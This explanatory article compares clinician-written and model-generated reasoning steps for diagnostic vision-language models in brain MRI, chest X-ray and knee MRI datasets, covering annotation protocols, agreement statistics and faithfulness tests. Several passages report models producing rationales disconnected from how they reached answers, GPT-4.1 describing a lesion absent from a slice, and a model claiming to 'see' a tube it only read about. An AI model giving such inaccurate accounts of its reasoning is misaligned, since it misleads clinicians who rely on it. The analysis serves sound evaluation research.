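# Expert-Verified Reasoning Steps versus Model-Generated Rationales for Diagnostic AI in Medical Imaging

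## What a step-by-step diagnosis record contains

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text and writes text. Asked about a medical scan, it can give only a diagnosis, or it can first write out where the evidence lies in the image, what is visible there, how severe it is and which disease follows. Researchers call this written reasoning a rationale, or a chain of thought. Models learn to produce rationales from examples. Clinicians can write or check these examples, but this is slow and expensive. Having another AI model write them is faster and cheaper but introduces unchecked errors. Whether the clinicians' work makes the resulting model more trustworthy is an open question, and the two main controlled comparisons date only from October 2025 and April 2026.

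### From scan to sentence

Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe a common design. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, often by dividing it into small patches and computing how they relate. A projection module then converts those features into the format the language model uses for tokens, which are words and word fragments. The language model processes the image and question together and generates its answer one token at a time.

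The model can draw on the image features again as it generates each word, but nothing in this mechanism forces it to use them. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* states that the mechanism ensures the text is based on the image, which seems too strong.

Developers usually adapt an existing model to medicine by supervised fine-tuning: they supply an image, a question and a target text, and adjust the model until the target text becomes more probable. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, write the probability of a target text Y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, given an image I and a question Q, as a product:

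P(Y | I, Q) = P(y₁ | I, Q) × P(y₂ | I, Q, y₁) × … × P(y_T | I, Q, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The model predicts each token from the image, the question and everything it has already written. If the target text puts the steps before the diagnosis, the diagnosis can therefore depend on the steps. But the image is still an input at that point, so the model can also predict the diagnosis directly from the image without using the steps.

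### Why a bare diagnosis is hard to check

If a model answers only "mild dementia," doctors can't examine its reasoning when they disagree, or tell whether it used the same evidence they did when they agree. Hartsock and colleagues count this kind of "black-box" decision among the major barriers to clinical trust.

Research on Alzheimer's disease provides a real example of this worry. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers, which output only a label, to separate 990 scans of Alzheimer's patients from 990 scans of cognitively normal people of similar age and sex. They first used skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes everything outside the brain from the scan. Accuracy was about 82%. They then converted the same scans to black and white, which destroys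 the grey-level texture of the tissue but keeps its shape, and accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%. Maps of the image areas that contributed most to the decisions highlighted the outline of the brain, an edge that skull-stripping had introduced. When the same kind of network was used on scans that still included the skull, accuracy was about 71%.

The brain's outline is some evidence, since a shrinking brain changes shape. But a neurologist would not cite it, and it may shift when a hospital uses different software. Most of the labels were right, so nobody could have learned from them that the outline was being used as evidence.

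### One slice, three records

The following example describes an invented patient in the format of S-Chain, a dataset of about 12,000 brain MRI slices for which three doctors supplied a box around the relevant region, a short description, a grade and a dementia label. The invented slice shows the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory that Alzheimer's disease tends to shrink early. The grade comes from a standard scale for rating atrophy by eye, which here runs from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

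| | Answer-only data | Expert-written record | Synthetic rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | nothing | Box from (100, 120) to (140, 160), around the hippocampal region | Box from (120, 120) to (160, 160) |
| What | nothing | Moderately widened choroid fissure, slightly enlarged temporal horn, mild loss of hippocampal volume | Marked hippocampal shrinkage, with a small lesion pressing on the temporal lobe |
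| How severe | nothing | 2 out of 4 | 3 out of 4 |
| Diagnosis | Mild dementia | Mild dementia | Mild dementia |

(The choroid fissure and the temporal horn are fluid-filled spaces beside the hippocampus. They widen as it shrinks.)

All three records have the same correct label, so all three would pass a check of final answers, but their steps differ. The two boxes are the same size, 40 pixels by 40, but the synthetic one is 20 pixels too far to the side. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Here the shared area is 20 × 40 = 800 pixels and the total area is 1,600 + 1,600 − 800 = 2,400, so the IoU is 0.33. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. IoU is a fairly harsh measure, since these boxes score only a third even though half of each lies inside the other.

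The lesion in the synthetic column is based on a real case. To build a synthetic comparison set, Le-Duc and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each image with the correct diagnosis as a hint. They asked it for the disease area, then a description, then a grade, and fed each answer into the next prompt. For one slice, GPT-4.1 described an "extra-axial lesion in the left frontal region with mass effect", meaning a growth outside the brain tissue that presses on it. The doctors had found no atrophy in that slice and "only widening of choroid fissure". The order of the prompts probably matters, because a model that starts from the diagnosis and has to name a disease area will name one whether or not the slice shows anything.

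### Who wrote the steps

"Expert" and "synthetic" are the ends of a range, and many datasets sit somewhere between them.

At one end, a clinician produces the steps, as in S-Chain and *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026). For *CheXthought*, 501 radiologists and radiology trainees in 71 countries talked through chest X-rays while using the cursor to trace the areas they were discussing. Software transcribed their speech, and they corrected the transcripts. Both datasets contain expert-written rationales, although those in *CheXthought* began as speech.

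A model drafts an expert-checked rationale, and a clinician then reviews it. *Step-CoT* (Fan, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to rearrange clinicians' existing reports for 10,068 chest X-ray studies into seven steps each, from detection to diagnosis. The model worked from the reports, not the images. Where a report gave no direct support for a step, the protocol allowed "clinically valid inferences". One physician then reviewed "all diagnostic procedures and data labels", but it is unclear whether that meant reading every one of the roughly 70,000 pieces of reasoning. So the findings come largely from clinicians, and the reasoning between them comes from the model. Provenance should therefore be given for each step, because a single label for the whole dataset hides these differences.

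In some records, a model writes the rationale and software filters it, with no clinician reviewing each case. In *MedCoT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an "Initial Specialist" proposes a rationale, a "Follow-up Specialist" judges whether it is valid and rewrites it if not, and a "Diagnostic Specialist" gives the answer. The first two are both Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 under different instructions. The filter catches some errors but misses others. In one case that Liu and colleagues present, the first specialist wrongly reported air in the space between the lungs, the second agreed, and the final answer was also wrong.

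The least-checked records contain the model's text unchanged, and it is used for training in that form. Sharma and colleagues trained a comparison model on GPT 5.2's rationales this way and describe no filtering.

Papers use "expert-verified" to mean different things. Liu and colleagues apply it to their system, MedCoT, although no human expert verifies anything in it. The "mixture of experts" in its final stage is a network with specialised sub-networks. Le-Duc and colleagues use the same phrase for steps that doctors wrote and agreed on. The comparison table in *S-Chain* lists MedCoT's rationales as "human-verified", and the one in *Step-CoT* credits them with "expert validation". In both tables, a dataset validated by AI agents also has a tick for expert involvement. To know what "expert-verified" means in a given paper, a reader has to look up who the expert was, what they saw (the image,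 the report or only the draft) and whether they saw every case.

### Four things that "trustworthy" can mean

A claim that a diagnostic model is trustworthy can refer to any of four properties, and a model can have any one of them without the others. The first is a correct diagnosis. The second is correct steps, meaning that a competent reader would accept the description and the grade. The third is grounding, which is the link between a statement in the steps and the image region that supports it. The fourth is faithfulness, which means that the steps determined the answer and that different steps would have led to a different one.

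The synthetic record above has a correct diagnosis but wrong steps. Asking a model for steps also doesn't ensure that its diagnosis is correct. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), several kinds of models answered medical image questions less accurately when the prompt told them to reason first.

A model can draw the right box, describe the widening correctly, grade it 2 and still reach the wrong diagnosis by writing "no dementia". The guidelines behind S-Chain treat a grade of 2 as abnormal in patients under 75 but not in older patients, and the slice doesn't come with an age. The same guidelines describe the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as primarily clinical, with imaging in support, so even correct steps from one image are not enough to establish the diagnosis.

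Steps that are correct but not grounded in the image are harder to spot. Suppose that most mild cases in the training data have a grade of 2 and a remark about the choroid fissure. A model may then write the same remark for any scan it labels as mild, and for the invented patient the remark happens to be true. A good IoU would not prove grounding either, since the hippocampus sits in roughly the same place in every well-aligned slice of this type, and a model could put the box there whatever the scan shows. To test for grounding, somebody has to change the image, for example by covering the hippocampus, and see whether the description changes too.

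Finally, a model might describe the hippocampus accurately, from the right pixels, and still base its diagnosis on the outline of the brain, like the classifiers of Tinauer and colleagues. A doctor checking each sentence of the rationale would find nothing wrong. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work that found such rationales, plausible but disconnected from the model's actual computation. The way to detect them is to edit the text. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, change exactly one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning and check whether the answer changes to the one the altered reasoning implies. In the running example, that would mean replacing "mild loss of hippocampal volume" with "normal hippocampal volume" in a rationale that rests on that one finding. If the model still answers "mild dementia", its answer didn't depend on that sentence.

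A faithful rationale can still be wrong. If a model bases its diagnosis on a lesion that isn't there, a rationale that cites the lesion is faithful, and a doctor would at least have a chance of catching the error.

A doctor who checks a training record can confirm that the diagnosis fits, the description is right and the box is in the right place. But the doctor can't tell from the record how a model trained on it will reach its own answers. Expert verification might make faithful reasoning more likely, because true steps are more useful than false ones for predicting the label. Only tests on the trained model can confirm this.

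### The case for each source

The argument for experts is that a qualified person has looked at this patient's image. When a doctor writes that the fissure is wide and the hippocampus slightly small, they are describing visible evidence, and a model can learn to connect those words with the pixels. A model-written sentence may describe the image or only what usually goes with the diagnosis, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

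The main argument against relying on experts is that there aren't enough of them. Radiologists and trainees took a median of 5.3 minutes per rationale in *CheXthought*, and S-Chain's 12,000 slices come from only 64 patients. A model can write a rationale for every image in an archive, in one format and one vocabulary. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for doing without manual rationales, which they describe as costly and hard to keep consistent and complete. Software can also place some boxes more consistently than people do. *Citrus-V* (2025), which describes a medical vision-language model, computed simulated X-rays from CT scans and used the same geometry to transfer the organ outlines, producing boxes "free from inter-observer variability". Consistency is much less of an advantage in written rationales, because a model can make the same error consistently.

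Experts do vary, and the standard measure of how much is kappa, the agreement between readers corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors sort 100 slices into "atrophy" and "no atrophy" and agree on 80. If each calls half the slices atrophied, they would agree on 50 by chance alone, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each calls 90 of the 100 atrophied, they would agree on 82 by chance, and the same 80 matches give a kappa slightly below zero. Among the radiologists in Sharma and colleagues' study, a version of kappa for more than two readers ranged from 0.92 for a collapsed lung to 0.23 for a catch-all category of changes in the lining of the lungs, such as thickening and scarring. Pneumonia had the second-lowest value, 0.30, so two radiologists' records may well contradict each other on pneumonia even if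 both worked carefully.

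## How clinicians annotate each step and how far they agree

How much two doctors' annotations differ depends partly on what a project asks them to record. Doctors who pick a grade from 0 to 4 can differ in only a few ways, while those who talk freely about a scan can differ in findings, order, emphasis and wording. S-Chain uses a fixed form and CheXthought records speech, so their agreement figures measure rather different things.

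### The S-Chain form

The scans in S-Chain come from OASIS, a public collection of three-dimensional brain MRI scans of several hundred people with and without dementia. OASIS gives a Clinical Dementia Rating, a clinician's score of how far a person's memory and daily functioning have declined. The rating applies to the whole person and does not show where in the brain the evidence lies. Le-Duc and colleagues had three specially trained doctors from three institutions identify those locations, each working alone at first.

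The doctors first picked the four or five slices that showed the anatomy and damage most clearly in each of three regions: the medial temporal lobe (which contains the hippocampus), the parietal cortex towards the back of the head, and the posterior cingulate, a strip of cortex on the midline. That would make at most 15 slices per scan, but the finished dataset has 12,325 slices from 64 patients, or about 193 per patient. OASIS holds several scans of each person, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Many of the slices must be near-copies of one another, so they contain far less variety than slices from 12,000 patients would.

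On each slice, the doctors then drew boxes by hand around visible signs such as shrunken tissue or widened fluid spaces. They wrote a short note on what each box showed and graded it using three visual rating scales, scoring the left and right sides of the brain separately. Clinicians had developed these scales long before vision-language models existed. Software can measure the volume of the hippocampus, but different programs draw its border in different places, and many clinics find it more practical to grade by eye.

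The Scheltens scale rates atrophy of the medial temporal lobe on coronal slices, which cut the head from ear to ear. It looks at three features:

| Grade | Choroid fissure | Temporal horn | Hippocampal volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 1 | Mildly widened | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | Moderately widened | Slightly enlarged | Slightly reduced |
| 3 | Markedly widened | Moderately enlarged | Moderately reduced |
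| 4 | Markedly widened | Markedly enlarged | Markedly reduced |

Most of the boundaries between grades are adverbs, and one doctor's "mildly" can easily be another's "moderately".

The Pasquier scale rates shrinkage of the whole cortex from 0 to 3. At 1, some grooves between the brain's folds have opened but the folds are still full. At 2, the folds have lost volume, and at 3 they are as thin as a knife blade. The Koedam scale also runs from 0 to 3 and applies similar criteria to the back of the brain, viewed in three planes. It helps with early or unusual forms of Alzheimer's disease, although Le-Duc and colleagues cite a study in which it performed better in moderate and severe disease than in mild cases.

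The same grade can mean different things for the diagnosis, depending on facts about the patient that a slice doesn't show. Le-Duc and colleagues cite a finding that sex and education matter as well as age. At age 75, a Scheltens score of 2 is already abnormal for women with little education, while for men and highly educated women the threshold is 2.5, averaged over the two sides.

The notes and the grades overlap heavily. In the invented record in the previous section, the note just restates the definition of grade 2. Doctors following the protocol are supposed to justify each grade by the features in the scale, which encourages this overlap. Such notes are easy to compare and check, but they leave little room for anything the scales don't cover, such as an old stroke, and the "what" and "how severe" steps often repeat the same information.

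The last step is the dementia label, and some patients have more than one. Le-Duc and colleagues count 27 patients with no dementia, 30 with mild dementia and 13 with moderate dementia, which makes 70 labels for 64 patients. They explain that one patient can have different labels on different slices, but not how the labels came to differ. Dementia is a condition of the person, so it can't be mild in one slice and moderate in the next. For patients with more than one label, at least, the label seems to be a judgement of how the slice looks rather than a clinical diagnosis.

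The three doctors then compared their work and kept only the annotations that at least two of them agreed on. Linguists corrected machine translations of the remaining English records into 15 other languages.

### Speech and a cursor

Sharma and colleagues built CheXthought to capture the reasoning that a finished radiology report leaves out. Its 501 annotators spoke their reasoning aloud while tracing on the X-ray with a cursor, using a web browser with standard zoom and contrast tools. The software matched each cursor movement to the words spoken at the same time. The project collected 103,592 rationales for 50,312 X-rays, or just over two per image. The median rationale has 117 words and 66 cursor points.

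The platform partly structured the annotators' speech, with separate fields for components such as image quality and search order, tubes and devices, observations, uncertainty, final findings and comparison with earlier images. Sharma and colleagues concede that this structure may have reduced the natural variety of the reasoning, but it left the content of each field open. Annotators could speak in their own language. If they gave no English version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated the rationale and a native speaker checked the translation.

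Fully qualified radiologists made up 44% of the annotators and produced about a third of the rationales. Residents and fellows, who were still in training, produced the rest. Annotators could not choose their cases, and each patient's series of images went to a single annotator in date order. A panel of 20 senior radiologists then reviewed the output for "fidelity to the original reasoning". Because fidelity is a different standard from correctness, a faithful record of a mistaken reading would presumably pass.

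The results that follow are harder to interpret because annotators could open the radiologist's original report on an image after about two minutes. Sharma and colleagues did this to imitate practice, where radiologists form an impression before they consult a colleague or an earlier report. Three quarters of the rationales took at least 2.5 minutes, so in most cases the report was available before the annotator had finished. For later images in a series, annotators could also have seen the reports on the earlier ones. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many annotators opened the report or changed their minds after reading it.

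### One surgeon and 7,970 knees

*3DReasonKnee* (Sambara, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 494,000 records built from 7,970 knee MRI scans in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of knee disease. Each record has a question about one part of the knee, a three-dimensional box around that part, a series of reasoning steps and one or more severity grades. The abstract describes the steps as "clinician-generated", which is true in a limited sense. Several people and a piece of software each handled part of the work on them.

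The boxes come mostly from software. Two radiologists and an orthopaedic surgeon outlined the structures of the knee by hand in 100 scans. Sambara and colleagues trained nnU-Net, a standard outlining program, on these outlines and then ran it on every scan. They compared the program's outlines with the experts' using the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. The mean was 0.717, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.56. The worst region, a small area at the top of the shinbone, scored 0.545, or an IoU of about 0.37. Sambara and colleagues consider even this score acceptable for clinical purposes but give no threshold.

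Expert readers in the Osteoarthritis Initiative had already graded the scans with MOAKS, a standard system that rates cartilage damage, bone spurs and other features separately for each part of the knee.

One orthopaedic surgeon with more than seven years of experience in knee surgery wrote 62 questions and the reasoning steps for them. Applying the 62 questions to 7,970 scans gives 494,140, the size of the dataset. That is too many rationales to write by hand, so the steps must be templates that the pipeline combined with the existing grades. The published examples fit this explanation. In one about cartilage, the first two steps explain what healthy cartilage looks like and how the scale works, so they would suit any patient. Only the third is about the knee in question, and it uses the scale's own terms, describing a lesion that covers "over 75%" of the surface.

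The surgeon's expertise therefore went into the general method. Whether a sentence is true of a particular knee depends on the accuracy of an earlier grade and on how well the template expresses it. This may be quite reliable, since expert readers assigned the grades from the images. But it is weaker verification than one would expect from the abstract, because the person who wrote the reasoning didn't need to see the scan.

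### What each design gives up

| | S-Chain | CheXthought | 3DReasonKnee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | A doctor draws boxes on each slice | A radiologist or trainee traces with the cursor while speaking | Software places 3D boxes, after training on 100 hand-outlined scans |
| Reasoning | A doctor writes a short note | The same person speaks and edits the transcript | One surgeon writes steps for 62 questions |
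| Severity | A doctor grades on standard scales | The annotator's own words | Existing scores from the source study |
| Disagreement | Two of three must agree, or the label goes | Every reading stays | One author, so none in the reasoning |

A fixed form gives every record the same parts, so researchers can train and score each part separately, but the main thing it loses is the clinician's uncertainty. In CheXthought, about 61% of the rationales contain hedges such as "likely" or "cannot exclude". Hedges appeared in 44% of rationales for good-quality images and 84% for poor ones, which suggests that they carry information. The S-Chain form has no step for uncertainty, so a doctor who is unsure between grades 1 and 2 has to choose one.

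It also fixes the order, and S-Chain always starts with the box. The annotators in CheXthought often surveyed the chest before focusing on one finding. They reached tubes and other devices within the first four cursor points in 65% of cases, but fluid in the lungs (edema) in only about 5%. Those who came to a collapsed lung after the fourth point matched the original report 72% of the time, compared with 40% for those who went there at once. The images may have differed in difficulty, so this is weak evidence about which order is better, but it is a reason not to assume that good reasoning begins at the decisive spot.

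A box marks the extent of a finding, and a model can learn to reproduce its coordinates. A cursor trace also covers the normal areas that the reader checked, which matters because much of radiology consists of ruling things out. But a trace of the whole search is a poor guide to where the lesion is unless each point is matched to the words spoken with it. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that a cursor misses the rapid, often unconscious eye movements that eye-tracking equipment would pick up.

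Because one surgeon wrote the templates, they are consistent, but if the surgeon misunderstood a criterion, the same mistake can appear in the records of all 7,970 scans, once for every part of the knee to which the criterion applies. A second author would at least have exposed the mistake. With many readers, mistakes differ from one record to the next, so each does less damage but is harder to tell from a legitimate difference of opinion.

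### What 100% agreement means in S-Chain

Le-Duc and colleagues report "100% inter-annotator agreement" among the labels they kept, which follows from their rule of dropping labels on which the doctors disagreed. They don't report how often the doctors agreed beforehand or how many annotations they dropped, so we can infer almost nothing from the 100% about how reliable the grades are.

To see why, suppose that three doctors assign Scheltens grades at random. The probability that they choose three different grades is (5 × 4 × 3) / 5³ = 0.48. At least two would match in the other 52% of cases, so more than half of the slices would be kept. Agreement on those slices, counted this way, would be 100%.

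A less extreme example is more instructive. Suppose that each doctor independently gives the right grade 60% of the time, one grade too low 20% of the time and one grade too high 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 slices:

- At least two doctors agree on the right grade for 648.
- At least two agree on the same wrong grade for 208.
- All three differ for the remaining 144, which the rule drops.

Any two of these doctors agree only 44% of the time. The dataset would still show 100% agreement on 856 slices, and about 24% of those slices would have the wrong grade.

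On each of the 144 dropped slices, one doctor is right, one is too low and one is too high, so the middle grade is correct. If the project had used the middle grade for all 1,000 slices, it would have kept every slice and had 792 correct grades, or 79%, compared with 76% of the slices that the majority rule keeps. These error rates are invented, and the real doctors may have done much better. But the example shows that a majority rule is a strange choice for an ordered scale, because it drops a slice graded 1, 2 and 3 but keeps one graded 1, 1 and 4.

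It is also uncertain whether three doctors read every slice. Le-Duc and colleagues estimate about 5 minutes per slice and 600 hours in total for the three doctors. That is enough time for 7,200 readings, but reading every slice three times would require about 37,000 readings. Either the doctors worked much faster than estimated or most slices had fewer than three readers.

The rule is even harder to interpret for boxes and notes. Two people almost never draw exactly the same box or write exactly the same sentence, so somebody has to decide how similar two annotations must be to count as agreement, and the paper gives no criterion. In the dataset's accompanying notice, Le-Duc and colleagues warn that the data may contain "human or machine annotation errors".

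### Agreement on findings

CheXthought gives better evidence of agreement because it kept every reading. Sharma and colleagues calculated kappa for 14 labels on 22,712 images with 47,297 readings, so most of these images had only two readers. They also checked how often the annotators named a finding that was in the original report.

| Label | Kappa between readers | Share of the report's findings that annotators also named |
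|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.92 | 55% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.90 | 83% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.89 | 74% |
| Support devices | 0.78 | 79% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.71 | 65% |
| No finding | 0.71 | 40% |
| Fracture | 0.70 | 47% |
| Atelectasis (partly deflated lung tissue) | 0.69 | 50% |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 0.61 | 42% |
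| Lung lesion | 0.60 | 30% |
| Lung opacity (any abnormal white area) | 0.44 | 71% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened centre of the chest) | 0.36 | 35% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37% |
| Other pleural findings | 0.23 | 20% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to vague definitions. For example, readers tend to name the specific thickening or scar they see instead of using the umbrella term "other pleural findings". Rarity doesn't explain the low values, since fractures, which look distinctive, reach 0.70 despite appearing in fewer than 1% of the rationales.

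Pneumonia is an infection, and an X-ray shows only the white patch that the infection causes. One reader may label that patch "opacity", another "consolidation" and a third "pneumonia". They would disagree on three labels despite seeing the same thing, because they differ in how far they go from the observation towards a diagnosis. The table only partly supports the idea that readers agree on descriptions and disagree on conclusions, because "lung opacity" is almost purely descriptive and its kappa is just 0.44.

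Agreement rose somewhat with experience, from a kappa across the labels of 0.68 among second-year residents to 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists. A second analysis in the same paper, which compared pairs of groups, gave lower values within each group, from 0.50 to 0.74, so the ranking of the groups seems more reliable than the level of agreement.

One reason to be careful with the high values is that annotators can open the original report. If two annotators both adjust their findings to match it, they will agree without having reached those findings independently. They can't always have copied the report, or the last column would be close to 100%, but the published figures don't show how much of the agreement comes from copying.

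The other concerns pneumothorax. Annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92, yet they named only 55% of the cases in the reports. They may have overlooked the same small ones, or the reports may have drawn on information that the image didn't show. The report is also only one radiologist's opinion, as Sharma and colleagues point out. The high kappa therefore doesn't establish that the readers were right. On a separate set of 300 images, the mean disagreement rate for pneumothorax was 37.6%, the highest of the nine labels in that analysis. Although the images and the calculation were different, the two results are hard to reconcile, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

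### Agreement on regions and wording

To measure agreement on regions, Sharma and colleagues turned each person's cursor points into a map and computed the IoU for 56,248 pairs of annotators. The mean was 0.60, which is the IoU of two 40-by-40-pixel boxes when one sits 10 pixels to the side of the other. A good part of this overlap may only reflect that everybody looks at the lungs and the heart, because IoU, unlike kappa, does not correct for chance. When Sharma and colleagues divided the chest into 16 zones, a typical search passed through 6 to 12 of them. Two people who each picked 10 zones at random would share about 6, for an IoU of roughly 0.45. The comparison is loose because the 0.60 was computed on finer maps.

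The breakdown also suggests that the traces do not mainly mark the abnormality. The median IoU hardly changes with the finding (0.60 for pneumothorax, 0.64 for edema), whereas one would expect a larger difference between a compact finding and a diffuse one if they did. Qualified radiologists' traces also overlapped slightly less than those of second-year residents (0.60 against 0.63), although the radiologists agreed more on what the image showed. This may be because experienced readers search in more individual ways.

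Annotators agreed least on wording. Sharma and colleagues compared the rationales using a language model trained on clinical notes, which represents words as lists of numbers and gives similar lists to terms with similar meanings, such as "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly". Two rationales for the same image scored 0.35 on average, where 1 means identical texts. When the researchers pooled all the rationales from each continent, North America and Asia scored 0.945, because the annotators share a vocabulary and their individual differences in using it average out in a large pool.

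The score of 0.35 is a poor measure of how often the reasoning conflicts. It falls when one person raises a diagnosis that the other never considered, but it also falls when two people list the same findings in a different order or level of detail, which is harmless.

Agreement tends to look higher in datasets where experts review existing text. *OphReason-Vision Dataset* (2025), a collection of 15,418 reasoning chains about eye disease, reports a kappa of 0.82 for its expert review. But reviewers of the same chain start from the same words, and agreeing that a text is acceptable is much easier than independently writing the same text. The two kinds of agreement are therefore not directly comparable.

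### One image, several acceptable rationales

Two radiologists can both be right about fluid around a lung and still write rationales that have little in common and may even rely on different evidence. Where CheXthought's images came with a patient history or similar context, 55% of the rationales referred to it. On 25,666 images, at least one annotator used the context and at least one didn't. Neither approach was clearly better. Annotators who used the context matched the original report more often by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and context helped on 29% of these images and hurt on 27%.

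Some ways of searching an image seem to be worse than others. Annotators who searched a wide area agreed with the report 78% of the time, compared with 68% for those who stayed in a narrow central area. The variety among experts is a reason to accept several rationales for an image, but not every rationale is acceptable. One that describes a lesion where there is none is wrong however it is phrased.

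This weakens the case for treating an expert's text as the correct answer for the reasoning steps, as a confirmed diagnosis is for the final label. The text is one of several that competent readers would write. If researchers score a model by how closely its words match that text, they will mark down good reasoning that takes another form, and a second radiologist would lose points too. A fair test would report a second expert's score on the same measure, but a dataset with a single rationale per image can't provide it. Grades come closer to having one right answer, which is probably the best argument for S-Chain's fixed form, though it is not unusual for careful doctors to differ by one grade.

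Dropping the disputed cases hides all of this, and the dropped cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Three different Scheltens grades always span at least two steps. For a 70-year-old, grades of 1, 2 and 3 run from normal to clearly abnormal, so the doctors disagreed about whether anything was wrong. A hospital would probably want help with exactly these scans. S-Chain's doctors had already removed some difficult material by choosing the clearest slices.

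A model trained on what remains gets no examples of scans that experts can't settle. If the test slices passed through the same filter, its score will also overstate how well it would perform in a clinic, where nobody removes ambiguous patients in advance. Le-Duc and colleagues stress that their test set has a realistic mix of diagnoses (36% no dementia, 27% mild and 36% moderate), but it could still contain too large a share of easy cases.

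Keeping the disagreement also means keeping some errors, and about two thirds of CheXthought's rationales come from people still in training. Two readings per image can show that the readers differ but not which of them is right, and a model may have to learn from two contradictory texts. The benefit is that a model can also learn from the disagreement itself. Sharma and colleagues trained one to predict from an image how much its readers would differ.

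A project can publish the individual readings alongside a majority or middle grade for users who need a single target. S-Chain's doctors had already produced the disputed readings, so releasing them would have taken very little extra work.

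## How models generate rationales and who checks them

In many projects, a language model writes the rationales instead of clinicians. A model that sees only the image will often get the diagnosis wrong, so developers tend to also give it the correct answer, a radiologist's report, the article in which the image appeared, or the outlines of the organs. This extra material largely determines which parts of the rationale deserve trust.

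### Starting from the diagnosis

GPT-4.1 already had the correct dementia label when it wrote S-Chain's synthetic rationales. In their published prompts, Le-Duc and colleagues ask for a description of "the physical features of this lesion" and refer to "this lesion" again when they ask for a grade.

The wording of the published prompts assumes a lesion, and "nothing abnormal" isn't offered as an answer. About 42% of S-Chain's slices are labeled "no dementia", and for these GPT-4.1 received the hint that the patient had no dementia and then had to find the disease area. Mistakes can also build up from step to step, since a misplaced box leads to a description of the wrong tissue and then to a grade based on that description. The only grading scale named in the prompts is Koedam's, one of the three the doctors used.

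GPT-4.1 had the diagnosis before it wrote its first reasoning step, so the steps couldn't change the diagnosis, whereas a doctor who reads a scan without knowing the diagnosis can reconsider when a finding is surprising. The model would presumably have justified a wrong label just as readily.

There is a decent argument for giving a model the answer anyway. Write I for the image, A for the correct answer and R for a rationale. Bayes' rule gives:

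P(R | I, A) ∝ P(R | I) × P(A | I, R)

The left side is the probability that the model writes this rationale when it is given the answer. The right side contains P(R | I), the probability that it would write the same rationale from the image alone, and P(A | I, R), the probability that the rationale would lead it to the correct answer. So a perfectly consistent model that is given the answer writes rationales it could have produced without it, and is more likely to write those that lead to the correct diagnosis, which is roughly what one wants in training data.

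But this only helps if the model can read the image. If GPT-4.1 can't distinguish a shrunken hippocampus from a healthy one, P(R | I) hardly depends on the slice, and giving it the answer just makes it produce the sentences that usually go with that diagnosis. Doctors who know a patient's dementia rating can also reason backwards from it, but they can at least see whether the fissure is wide.

The results suggest that GPT-4.1 often couldn't interpret the slices correctly. Le-Duc and colleagues report that its boxes were frequently missing or misplaced, and that it described lesions the images didn't support, such as the growth it reported in a slice without atrophy. They give examples of these errors but no counts, so it is hard to say how common each kind is. The box errors are probably more harmful than they seem, because a reviewer doesn't know where to look when a description has no box,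 and a model trained on a misplaced box may learn to associate the description with the wrong tissue.

### Starting from a radiologist's report

A radiology report contains the findings of somebody who looked at the image, so a model that works from one is less likely to invent a disease. But reports are incomplete, because radiologists write them to communicate results and don't mention everything they checked.

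For Step-CoT, Fan and colleagues took reports from three public collections and used DeepSeek-R1 to draw seven steps from each report, as answers to seven fixed questions. The questions cover whether there is an abnormal density, its distribution, its pattern, its location, its shape and margins, its effect on nearby structures, and the diagnosis. The answer was "N/A" if a question didn't apply and "No Answer" if the report lacked the information. The "No Answer" option is a sensible safeguard, but the protocol weakens it by allowing inferences.

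The steps average 9 to 25 words, depending on the collection, which leaves little room for made-up details. A few standard paths through the seven questions account for much of the dataset. Fan and colleagues see this regularity as a sign of clinical coherence. Part of it must come from the normal X-rays, which make up more than half of each collection, and some could reflect how DeepSeek-R1 generates text. A model trained on such regular sequences might learn to predict each step from the previous one without using the image.

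In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) lengthened reports to train their model, NV-Reason-CXR, whereas Step-CoT cuts them into short pieces. They first had radiologists think aloud about 100 chest X-rays. Each recording lasted 7 to 12 minutes and gave one to two pages of text. GPT-OSS-120b, a language model from OpenAI, then used the transcripts as style examples to rewrite about 100,000 hospital reports, expanding each from a paragraph or two to a page or two.

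In one published example, the original report mentions a small collapsed area of the right lung, a chest tube, a little fluid with some opacity, an enlarged heart and a clear left lung. GPT-OSS-120b's rewritten version adds that the windpipe and main airways are open, the right upper lobe looks relatively normal, there is no free air under the diaphragm, and the ribs, collarbones and shoulder blades are normal. The model's instructions were to comment on the absence of abnormalities as well as their presence, which may explain the additions. The instructions also called for a first-person narrative, so the model wrote "I do see a chest tube" even though it had only the text of the report.

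Most of these additions are probably true, because a radiologist who notices a broken rib will usually report it. But if the radiologist overlooked a fracture or thought it irrelevant, the rewritten text contains a false statement about the ribs. The same pipeline then turned the rewritten text into a structured report, which lists the open airways and normal bones as findings even though the radiologist mentioned neither. The report also says that the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) and the soft tissues are normal, which neither earlier version had stated.

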